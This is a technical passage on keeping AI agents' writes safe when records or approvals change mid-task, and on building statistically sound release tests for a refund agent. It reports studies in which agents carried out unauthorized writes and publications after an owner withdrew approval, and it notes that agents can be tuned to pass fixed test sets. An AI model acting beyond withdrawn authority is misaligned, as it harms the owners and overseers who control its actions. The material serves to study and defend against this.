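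The main test's result of no unsafe writes therefore depends on the guard's list of conditions being complete. The researchers developed the guard and the checking program for the same tasks, so both could miss the same errors. When they removed the policy condition, the guard missed every revoked permission. Removing the integrity condition had no effect, because another condition caught the same cases.

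A listed condition can also fail if the system checks it in the wrong place. In one arrangement, the software checked with a separate service that policy allowed the action, then wrote to the database. This was unsafe in 9.1% of forced trials, the ones in which somebody revoked the permission between the check and the write. With natural timing, it was unsafe in at most 0.5% of attempts.

Conditions that involve another table need cooperation from other programs. For the file deletion, the researchers added the condition "no job refers to this file" to the write. This stopped the deletion when a job's reference had already committed, but when adding the reference and deleting the file overlapped, all 100 trials still deleted a file that a job needed. Making both operations take the same lock first reduced these deletions to zero and raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.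 This works only if every program that can add a reference takes the lock.

### What the refusal tells the agent

After a refusal, the agent has to decide whether to try again. Zheng and colleagues gave four models different messages after 1,839 refusals. Every refusal followed an invalidating change, so every retry was unsafe:

| Content of the refusal | All four models | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma4-8B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
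|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version changed, with a reading from a replica | 48.2% | 96.5% | 43.3% | 26.9% | 21.8% |
| The version changed, with the true current state | 26.6% | 86.7% | 9.8% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| A condition failed, with the true current state | 5.2% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Which condition failed, with the value found | 1.6% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Supplying the true current state accounts for 21.6 of the 46.6 points between the top and bottom rows, and explaining that a condition had failed accounts for another 21.4. Naming the condition accounts for the remaining 3.6, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

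The models differed in a way that the averages don't show. For Gemma, Qwen and Phi, most of the improvement came from showing them the true state. Llama usually retried even when shown the true state, and mostly stopped once the message said that a condition had failed.

The message matters more with a version guard. A condition guard will refuse the same unsafe promotion again. But if the software rereads the record and retries with version 18, a version guard will let the promotion through because the record hasn't changed since that read. A version guard is therefore safe only if the agent examines the new state before retrying.

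### Rechecking only what a change affects

Many actions depend on facts in several systems, and some wait for days. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, treat a new version number as a reason to recheck a decision, without assuming that it is now wrong. Their software, ATR, stores the facts the agent read, the conditions that justify its action, and links between the two. When a fact changes, ATR follows the links and retests only the affected conditions.

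Their example is an £80 refund for a defective item, which an agent may issue under a limit of £100:

| Change while the refund waits | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Continue |
| A correction shows that the item was not defective | Plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block |

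A version guard would stop all five. ATR gave the intended response in all 210,000 runs, while software that replanned after every version change did so needlessly in all 84,000 runs where the change was safe. But the 210,000 runs repeat only 15 cases and used no language model, and the developers wrote both the conditions and the expected answers. The result shows that the program follows its rules correctly.

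ATR's selectivity saves little time by itself. With 4,093 recorded readings, ATR took 9.3 microseconds and a full recheck about 2.6 milliseconds, both much less than a model call takes. These timings excluded network queries, so the saving could be larger if each condition required one.

Missing links are the main weakness. When the researchers removed the only critical link at random in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe trials, ATR wrongly allowed the action in 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97%. A team can link every fact the agent read to its decision, but this requires more rechecking and doesn't help if nobody wrote the condition.

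ATR also needs the target system to enforce its result. In one sequence, ATR approved the refund, the policy changed in another system, and the refund then reached the order database. The database accepted the refund in all 100 repeats when it checked only the order's version, and rejected it in all 100 when it also checked the policy's version.

### When the approval changes but the record does not

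Suppose an agent has prepared a software release and the owner withdraws the only approval. The release file and its destination are unchanged, so a version guard lets the release through. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, addresses this with a rule called commit-time authorization. The service that carries out the action must find a justification that meets all of these requirements at the commit:

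- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it depended on are still true.
- Any earlier steps it required are complete.
- It covers this exact action, including the target and the content.
- Nobody has cancelled the part of the workflow that is asking.

All the requirements must hold for the same approval. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. Approval A covers version 7, and approval B covers version 8, but the owner has withdrawn B. A program that checks each requirement separately could accept a change because A is live and B matches the current version, although no live approval covers the change.

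Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for related faults that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the content of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection does not show how common the problem is.

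He also tested whether agents would notice a change themselves. Their instructions allowed a write only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model and setting, the owner changed one of these facts after the agent had begun, on services that did not check authority. The table shows how many runs finished with an unauthorized action:

| Model | No signal | A notice of the change | A tool for checking the status |
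|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. Without a signal, the agents' tools could not reveal 22 of the 36 changes, so some of these failures were unavoidable. The status tool mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked it after the change in 34 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet. A notice worked well for the three strongest models, but an approval can also disappear after the agent's last message, when only the service can catch it.

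Services that enforced the rule carried out no unauthorized actions. The design guaranteed this result, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The coding tasks better show what happens after a refusal. In twelve runs, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. The service refused, and in eleven of the runs the agent then published to a separately approved test site, as the instructions suggested. In all twelve comparable runs without the approval check, the agent published to the real site.

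If the approval and the record belong to different services, checking both before the write leaves time for either to change. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a permit that expires, works once and covers one exact action. The approval service issues the permit, and the service that holds the record uses it up in the same step as the write. If the owner withdraws the approval, the permit stays valid until it expires, so a 10-second permit can allow an action for about 10 seconds after the withdrawal. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) instead keeps policies, approvals and reservations in one PostgreSQL database, where a transaction can check them together. Its tests used scripted workloads without a language model.

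Commit-time authorization can also block safe work. In a test with LangChain, a common framework for building agents, the service applied all 62 writes that had a valid approval and refused 69 others. It refused 16 of those because somebody had changed a field that the agent never read, and the policy tied the approval to the version of the whole record. In all five cases where an agent sent two approved changes to one record in the same message, the first change raised the version, so the service refused the second.

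### Checking before a retry

None of these guards shows whether a timed-out request went through. Mansoor and colleagues' software queries whether it did before resending, includes an idempotency key with every attempt, and waits and queries again if the answer is unclear.

They tested this with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate action:

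| Fault level | Customer task, blind retry | Customer task, check first | Invoice task, blind retry | Invoice task, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The blind-retry agent had instructions not to check or use keys. The comparison therefore shows that checking is better than deliberately careless retrying, but not how much it would improve an ordinary agent.

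A separate comparison suggests that retrying adds little. Agents that checked and never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, with duplicates in 20%, compared with about 72% and 28% for agents that checked and then retried if necessary. The difference may be due to chance, but each retry creates another opportunity for error.

The key still matters when the check reads a lagging copy or misses a request in transit, but many tools don't accept one. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* found that only two of the eleven write operations that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key. It also found that when the software announced it would verify before retrying, a strong model stopped referring unclear cases to a person and relied on a check that couldn't see requests still in progress. If the system offers an authoritative status, it is safer to wait for it, as the waiting policy in *FinalityBench*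 did.

### Holding back what cannot be undone

Some failures involve several actions at once. An agent might book a flight, a hotel and a car and then email the traveller. If the car booking fails after the email has gone out, cancelling the rest will not recall the email. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, handle this by treating actions differently according to whether they can be reversed:

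- The agent makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them.
- Atomix holds the email.
- The agent's software declares the group of actions complete.
- Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive.
- If everything has succeeded, Atomix sends the email. Otherwise it discards the email and cancels the bookings.

In a test with 500 emails that should never have gone out, Atomix sent none. A method that only cancels earlier steps after a failure sent 400. Atomix's protection depends on a developer correctly marking the emails as irreversible. It sent 300 of the 500 when they were deliberately mismarked.

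Atomix recovers from failed calls about as well as restarting from a saved checkpoint does. On shop tasks from τ-bench with a 30% chance of a fault at each call, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leftover effects, restarting finished 16 (53%), and the other methods finished at most 7%. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints therefore comes from holding back irreversible actions, since restarting from a checkpoint sent 200 of the 500 emails.

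The same study compared ways to protect a record that several agents change. Four agents worked on one order, with a model call between reading and writing. Without protection, there were 3.0 conflicting writes per run. Locking the order separately for each read and write gave the same result, because the order was unlocked during the model call. A strict version check prevented the conflicts by refusing three writes per run. Atomix also prevented them, by restarting any action based on an outdated read.

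Atomix controls when an action may take effect, but relies on other software to check whether the action is allowed. When Santos-Grueiro tested Atomix with only record checks, it released ten publications, six of them unauthorized. After he added commit-time authorization, it released the four authorized publications and refused the other six. Atomix also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If it sends an email and the accompanying bank transfer then fails permanently, it can only record that the work was half completed.

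### Choosing between freshness and conditions

Strict freshness makes the most sense when nobody can confidently list the conditions an action depends on. The version guard stopped three of Zheng and colleagues' five unlisted hazards without anyone having foreseen them. Its needless refusals also leave a trace, whereas a condition missing from a list can let a bad action through unnoticed.

Freshness checks work best when the gap between reading a record and acting on it is short. If the record changes once every 10 minutes on average, an agent with a 90-second gap is refused 14% of the time. If it starts over after each refusal, it needs an average of e^(0.15), or about 1.16, attempts. With a 30-minute gap, it needs e^3, or about 20. An agent that can reread the changed record and decide again in 10 seconds, instead of starting over, avoids most repeat refusals, because the chance of another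 change in those 10 seconds is 1.7%.

Condition checks work better when records change often, approvals take hours and the rules are explicit. For example, a program can test whether an $80 refund is within a limit. Conditions can also let many agents use the same record. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, when sixteen workers held permits for the same version of a record, only one could write. If the real requirement is to stay within a budget, a condition could let all sixteen write as long as money remains.

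The choice can be put in terms of cost. Let h be the chance that a strict guard refuses a safe action and B the cost of that refusal. Let m be the chance that an invalidating change escapes the listed conditions but would have raised the version, and U the resulting loss. Strict freshness is cheaper when:

m × U > h × B

With the 90-second gap and one in ten changes invalidating, h is about 12.4%. Suppose a needless refusal costs $0.50 and the list misses a tenth of the invalidating changes, which makes m about 0.15%. Strict freshness is then cheaper if an unsafe action costs more than about $42, so the version guard would be justified for an $80 double refund but not for a $20 one. The inputs are invented, and none of these studies measured h or m in real use, so a team would have to estimate them from its own logs.

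A guard can also be strict about some fields and flexible about others. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) requires an exact match for the action, the person it is for, the scope of the authority and the policy version. It ignores identifiers that a system may regenerate without changing what the agent is allowed to do.

The refund agent could use a similar mixture. The write itself would check that nobody has refunded the order, that the warehouse's record exists and that the amount is within the limit. A colleague's note would not stop it. If a field with no rule changed, such as a new "fraud review" flag, the system would hold the refund and have the agent reread the order. Lyu, Ren and colleagues recommend the same treatment for any changed input that has no precise test, and a complete block if the input concerns authority or the action cannot be reversed.

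## How should a release test be built, and what does a pass show?

A release test has to show whether an agent avoids wrong actions when the timing is bad and still does its job when a change is harmless. For the refund agent, a small suite can cover both by testing all 12 combinations of three state conditions and four receipt conditions. While the agent works, the order may stay the same, a colleague may add a note to it, or a colleague may refund it. The warehouse's record of the returned goods may arrive on time, late, twice or never.

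### The twelve cells

When the record arrives on time or twice, the test software makes the change while holding the agent's refund request, so only a check at the commit can catch it. In the other runs, a careful agent has not yet sent a request, so the software makes the change while the agent waits. A late record arrives after the agent has answered the customer or after a maximum wait. If the record never arrives, the agent's queries to the warehouse's system also return nothing.

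| Warehouse's record | Order unchanged | Colleague adds a note | Colleague refunds the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Refund $80 once | Refund $80 once | Stop, and tell the customer that the refund has gone out |
| Late | Wait, reread the order, then refund $80 once | Wait, reread the order, then refund $80 once | Wait, reread the order, then stop |
| Twice | Refund $80 once, and ignore the second copy | Refund $80 once, and ignore the second copy | Stop, and issue nothing when the second copy arrives |
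| Never | Wait until the deadline, query the warehouse, then ask a person | Wait until the deadline, query the warehouse, then ask a person | Stop, and report the missing record to a person |

The agent should wait for the record until the time the warehouse promised has passed. If a direct query then finds nothing, it should ask a person. If it learns that a colleague has refunded the order, it should stop, whether or not the record has arrived. In the bottom right cell, it should also report the missing record, because the colleague may have issued the refund without it.

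The middle column follows the principle in *Authority at Commit Time* that an action may proceed after a change elsewhere, as long as every fact that governs it is still current. If a version guard refuses the refund because of the note, the agent can reread the order and try again. The cell still passes if $80 goes out once, but the extra time counts as waiting.

The agent should issue a refund in six cells and withhold it in the other six. An agent that never refunds anyone would score 50% if the checker tested only for refunds. The checker also has to confirm that, wherever the table requires it, the agent asked a person or told the customer.

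All the records in these cells confirm the return, so a few extra runs should instead deliver a record that the box was empty. This would catch an agent that issues a refund after any message from the warehouse.

### Choosing cases for a larger system

An agent with 20 different write actions would need 240 cells, or 6,000 runs at 25 per cell. A team that can't afford this should start with the actions it cannot undo. Within each group, it can rank actions by the number of changes to expect during the gap, which is the length of the gap multiplied by the rate at which others change the records involved. These figures are invented:

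| Order of testing | Can the shop undo it? | Typical gap | Changes by others | Expected changes per gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Delete a customer's data | No | 2 days | One every 8 days | 0.25 |
| 2. Refund an order | No | 90 seconds | One every 10 minutes | 0.15 |
| 3. Reserve stock | Yes | 30 seconds | One every minute | 0.5 |
| 4. Tag a support ticket | Yes | 10 seconds | One an hour | 0.003 |

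Stock reservations meet the most changes, but they come third because the shop can cancel them. How often an attempt meets a change depends heavily on the number of writers and the length of the gap. In the timed tests by Zheng and colleagues, the share of attempts that met a change ranged from 0% to 79%, and was above 70% in settings with sixteen writers and the longer of two gaps.

If the team has to drop receipt conditions as well, message loss is probably the one to keep. Sharma switched on one fault at a time in *FinalityBench*. For the policy that polls the systems by a fixed procedure, lost messages added $77.28 to the mean loss per task, delays added $25.71, and duplicates added nothing. The cost of duplicates depends on which systems the agent reads. They added $21.41 for the majority-vote policy, because it reads the ledger and the bank statement, where a repeated message looks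 like more money. Lost messages still added more for that policy, at $65.52.

Every real incident should become a permanent test, even if its action ranks low on the list. The incident log supplies the starting records, the agent's last read, the change, and each receipt's arrival time. The team should first run the new test on the version that failed. If that version passes, the test hasn't reproduced the problem. The team should then add a similar case in which the agent can safely act, so that nobody can fix the failure by making the agent refuse everything.

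It also becomes easy to tune an agent to pass a fixed set of old incidents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend generating new test variants, for example by renaming fields or reordering responses. For the refund agent, a generator could vary the amount, the product and the customer's wording while keeping the order of events that caused the incident.

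### What 300 clean runs establish

With 25 runs in each of the 12 cells, the suite has 300 runs. Suppose none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 the bound is about 1.0%, and for n = 25 it is about 11.3%. A clean suite supports the claim that the average failure rate over the 12 cells is below about 1%, but only that the rate in any particular cell is below about 11%. For example, if one cell failed 11.3% of the time and the other 11 never did, the average would still be only 0.94%.

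The 11.3% bound applies to a single cell chosen in advance. Dividing the 5% error allowance by 12 gives 95% confidence that the bounds hold in all 12 cells at once, but raises each cell's bound to about 20%.

Under these bounds, a release with a clean result could still fail often enough to matter. Suppose the shop issues 10,000 refunds a month, nearly all with the record on time, and a colleague's refund falls in the gap in 1.5% of cases. That makes 150 cases a month of the kind tested in the top right cell. At a failure rate of 11.3%, about 17 of them would end in a double refund, at a cost of about $1,360. Bringing the bound for that cell down to 1% takes 299 clean runs. It makes sense to add extra runs there rather than evenly across the cells, since doing the same for all 12 would take 3,588.

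A team can also get a clean result by repeating the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs in a row. If the team makes five attempts, and its changes between attempts don't affect the failure rate, the chance of at least one clean pass is about 22%. The test report should therefore list the failed attempts too.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

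The formula assumes the runs are independent, which they are not if all 25 runs in a cell use the same order. Suppose one order in ten contains wording that always makes the agent refund too early, and the rest never cause this failure. If the team picks one order at random and runs it 25 times, it has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If it uses 25 different orders, the chance is 0.9^25, or about 7%.

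In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give the general formula for M cases with N runs each:

variance of the average score = B / M + W / (M × N)

B is the variance of the true success rates between cases, and W is the average variance between runs of the same case. Running each case more times reduces only the term containing W. In a simulated example with 20 cases and 20 runs of each, the average score was 48.25%, with a correct standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate cases gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value.

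Sharma applied this to the 14,445 episodes in *FinalityBench*. He counted all runs of a task as one unit and each twin pair of tasks as one unit, which reduced the 321 tasks to 276 units. The 95% interval for the waiting policy's mean loss of $31.37 was then $16.28 to $48.27. When he generated a new set of tasks with the same software, the untuned polling policy's mean loss rose from $204.54 to $245.81, so the choice of cases can matter even when one generator produces them all.

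In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes how well a system does on a fixed set of test items from how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. The second estimate is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly on the test items but not on the wider population. A shop needs the second estimate, because next month's orders won't be the ones in the test.

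The 25 orders in a cell should therefore differ, especially in their wording. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that most coped well with injected technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Running the suite over several days also helps, because a provider fault on one afternoon could otherwise affect all 300 runs.

### Average success and repeated success

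A test that runs each order only once can't measure consistency. Suppose two agents both succeed in 90% of runs. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every order, while agent B always succeeds on nine orders out of ten and always fails on the tenth. If the test runs each order five times, A has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of handling a given order correctly every time, whereas B handles 90% of orders correctly every time.

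B is easier to manage because once the shop identifies the kind of order that B fails on, it can send those orders to a person. It can't predict which of A's runs will fail. NIST found a similar contrast between two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of data and the other about logical validity. A group of models averaged about 83% on each set, but their results on the table questions were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions.

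To measure consistency, a team can rerun five of the orders in each cell five more times, which adds 300 runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests reporting the result by counting how many cases the agent solves always, sometimes and never. Orders in the "sometimes" group deserve attention first, because the agent could easily have passed them in a single run.

A stricter measure is the chance that k runs of the same case all succeed. If C of N runs succeed, Milletarì and Kundu estimate it as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

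(C choose k) / (N choose k)

With 24 successes in 25 runs and k = 5, this gives 42,504 / 53,130, or 80%. Although the agent succeeded in 96% of runs, the estimate implies that about one in five series of five runs would include a failure. With 25 successes, the estimate is 100% and its estimated error is zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not prove that the agent never fails. In that case, the 11% bound is the better figure to report.

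### Separate criteria for harm, blocked work and delay

A release decision for the refund agent needs at least three measures. The thresholds here are examples, and a team would set its own from the cost of each problem:

| Measure | Runs that count | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe effects: a second refund, a refund without the record, or a refund of the wrong order | All 300 | None |
| Safe work blocked: the agent owes a refund and does not issue it | The 150 runs in which it should refund | At most 3 in total, and at most 1 in any cell |
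| Time lost before a refund, counted from when the agent has the record | The same 150 | Under 2 minutes in at least 95% of runs |
| Time lost before asking a person, counted from the warehouse's deadline | The 50 runs in which it should ask | Under 10 minutes in every run |

Three blocked refunds in 150 runs give an upper bound of about 5% on the rate of blocked refunds. Delay is measured from when the agent receives the record, because the agent is right to wait for it. If the agent waits 40 minutes for the record and issues the refund 30 seconds after receiving it, the delay is 30 seconds.

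The team should set these thresholds before the first run, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives the same advice and keeps its measures separate rather than combining them into one score. It also recommends more runs where results vary or mistakes would have serious consequences.

A combined score can hide a serious failure. Suppose a team averages three percentages:

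| | No unsafe effect | Safe work completed | On time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Second agent | 100% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

The first agent ranks higher, but it made three unsafe refunds in 300 runs. If all three were in one cell, it failed in 12% of that cell's runs. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe harm. They treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint.

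A release test that counts only completed work can also mislead. In the forced trials by Zheng and colleagues, writing without any check safely completed 54.5% of attempts, compared with 38.1% for the version guard, but the other 45.5% of unchecked attempts were all unsafe.

The thresholds should also depend on whether a person reviews the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues recommend higher requirements for an agent whose output takes effect without review than for one that drafts work for a person to approve. If an employee confirms every refund, an early proposal wastes a minute of the employee's time. But a tired reviewer may approve it anyway, so the test should still count it.

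Official guidance on reporting such results is recent and voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft that covers both language models and agents. Under the draft, evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims beyond what was tested, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. For the refund agent, a suitable claim would be: "In 300 forced runs on 300 simulated orders, this version issued no unsafe refund. The 95% upper bound on the unsafe refund rate is 1.0% on average and 11% for any one cell."

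In August 2026 NIST also announced an initial public draft of a framework for designing evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organizations that build their own tests.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass doesn't show how the workflow handles conditions missing from the suite. Suppose the customer's bank has already reversed the $80 charge. The order is still marked "not refunded" and the goods are back, so every check allows a refund, and the customer gets the money twice. A suite built from the same list of rules as the guard will miss this case, just as it would miss the five hazards that escaped Zheng and colleagues' condition guard.

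The suite also combines at most one change to the order with one receipt fault. The combined effect of several faults is hard to predict from their separate effects. In *FinalityBench*, loss and delay together cost the polling policy $89.81 per task, which is $13.18 less than the sum of their separate costs, because delaying a second message does less harm once the first has gone missing. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite effect. Their guard still blocked repeats of partly completed actions when they removed only the integrity check or only the duplicate check, but it allowed the repeats when they removed both.

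Long tasks add more combinations. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) find that success on separate parts of a task does not reliably lead to success on the whole. An agent that passes all 12 cells on single refunds may still mix up receipts when it works through 40 orders.

The checker can be wrong in the same way as the agent's rules. If the designer believes that a carrier's delivery scan is as good as the warehouse's record, both the guard and the checker will accept it, and the suite will report no failures. Published tests contain errors too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. Someone who didn't write the rules should therefore work out the expected result for a sample of cases by hand.

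A pass also applies only to the tested combination of model, software and tools. A model can improve on average and still get worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on 104 banking support tasks. Average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but success fell on 28 of the tasks. Many of the individual changes could be chance, since only 46 changes in either direction were statistically significant. Even so, this is a good reason to rerun every cell after an update and compare the results cell by cell.

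Finally, because the suite forces bad timing, it can't show how often bad timing occurs in practice. The 1.5% in the monthly estimate was an assumption. *FinalityBench* has the same limitation because Sharma chose plausible delays and did not measure them in a real payment system.

### What production logs and a staged rollout can add

A separate NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), treats monitoring after release as necessary even when systems have been tested before release. In comments on NIST's January draft, Princeton University researchers pointed to a growing number of field reports of agents doing worse in use than on benchmarks, though they called their own findings preliminary.

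Logs and a staged rollout, in which the agent handles a small share of orders first, help with some of the open questions more than others:

| Open question | Production logs | Staged rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions nobody listed | Help only if somebody compares refunds with an outside record, such as the bank's | Limits the loss until somebody notices |
| Several faults at once | Show which combinations occur, so that the team can test them | Meets common combinations but few rare ones |
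| A checker with the designer's mistake | Repeat the mistake if the same checker reads them | Helps if people review refunds independently |
| A changed model or tool | Reveal a change in behaviour if each entry records the versions | Exposes few orders to the new version |
| Different timing in use | Measure gaps, rates of change and delays directly | Measures them under real load |

Logs are most useful for timing. The shop can use a month of records to count how often a colleague changed an order between the agent's last read and its refund, and to measure how late the warehouse's messages were. It can then replace the invented 1.5% with the measured rate and delay the test's late record by amounts seen in the logs.

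Unlisted conditions are harder to catch, because a log entry for a harmful refund can look normal. People outside the design team are more likely to find them. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST programme that includes field tests with human users, partly to find effects that nobody knew of in advance. In the shop's case, a customer reveals an unlisted condition by writing that the bank has already returned the $80, and the team adds it to the permanent test suite.

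A rollout can begin with the agent only proposing refunds while people issue them. The shop can compare the agent's decisions with theirs at little risk, but this stage does not test the commit guard, because the agent's proposals do not take effect. The next stage might let the agent issue refunds on 1% of orders, with a daily limit on the total.

A rollout with no observed failures is weak evidence about rare races. If an invalidating change affects 1.5% of refunds, 1,000 live refunds include about 15 such cases. Even if none of them produces a double refund, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in such cases is about 18%. The shop would need about 6,700 live refunds to see as many invalidating changes as the suite forces in 100 runs.
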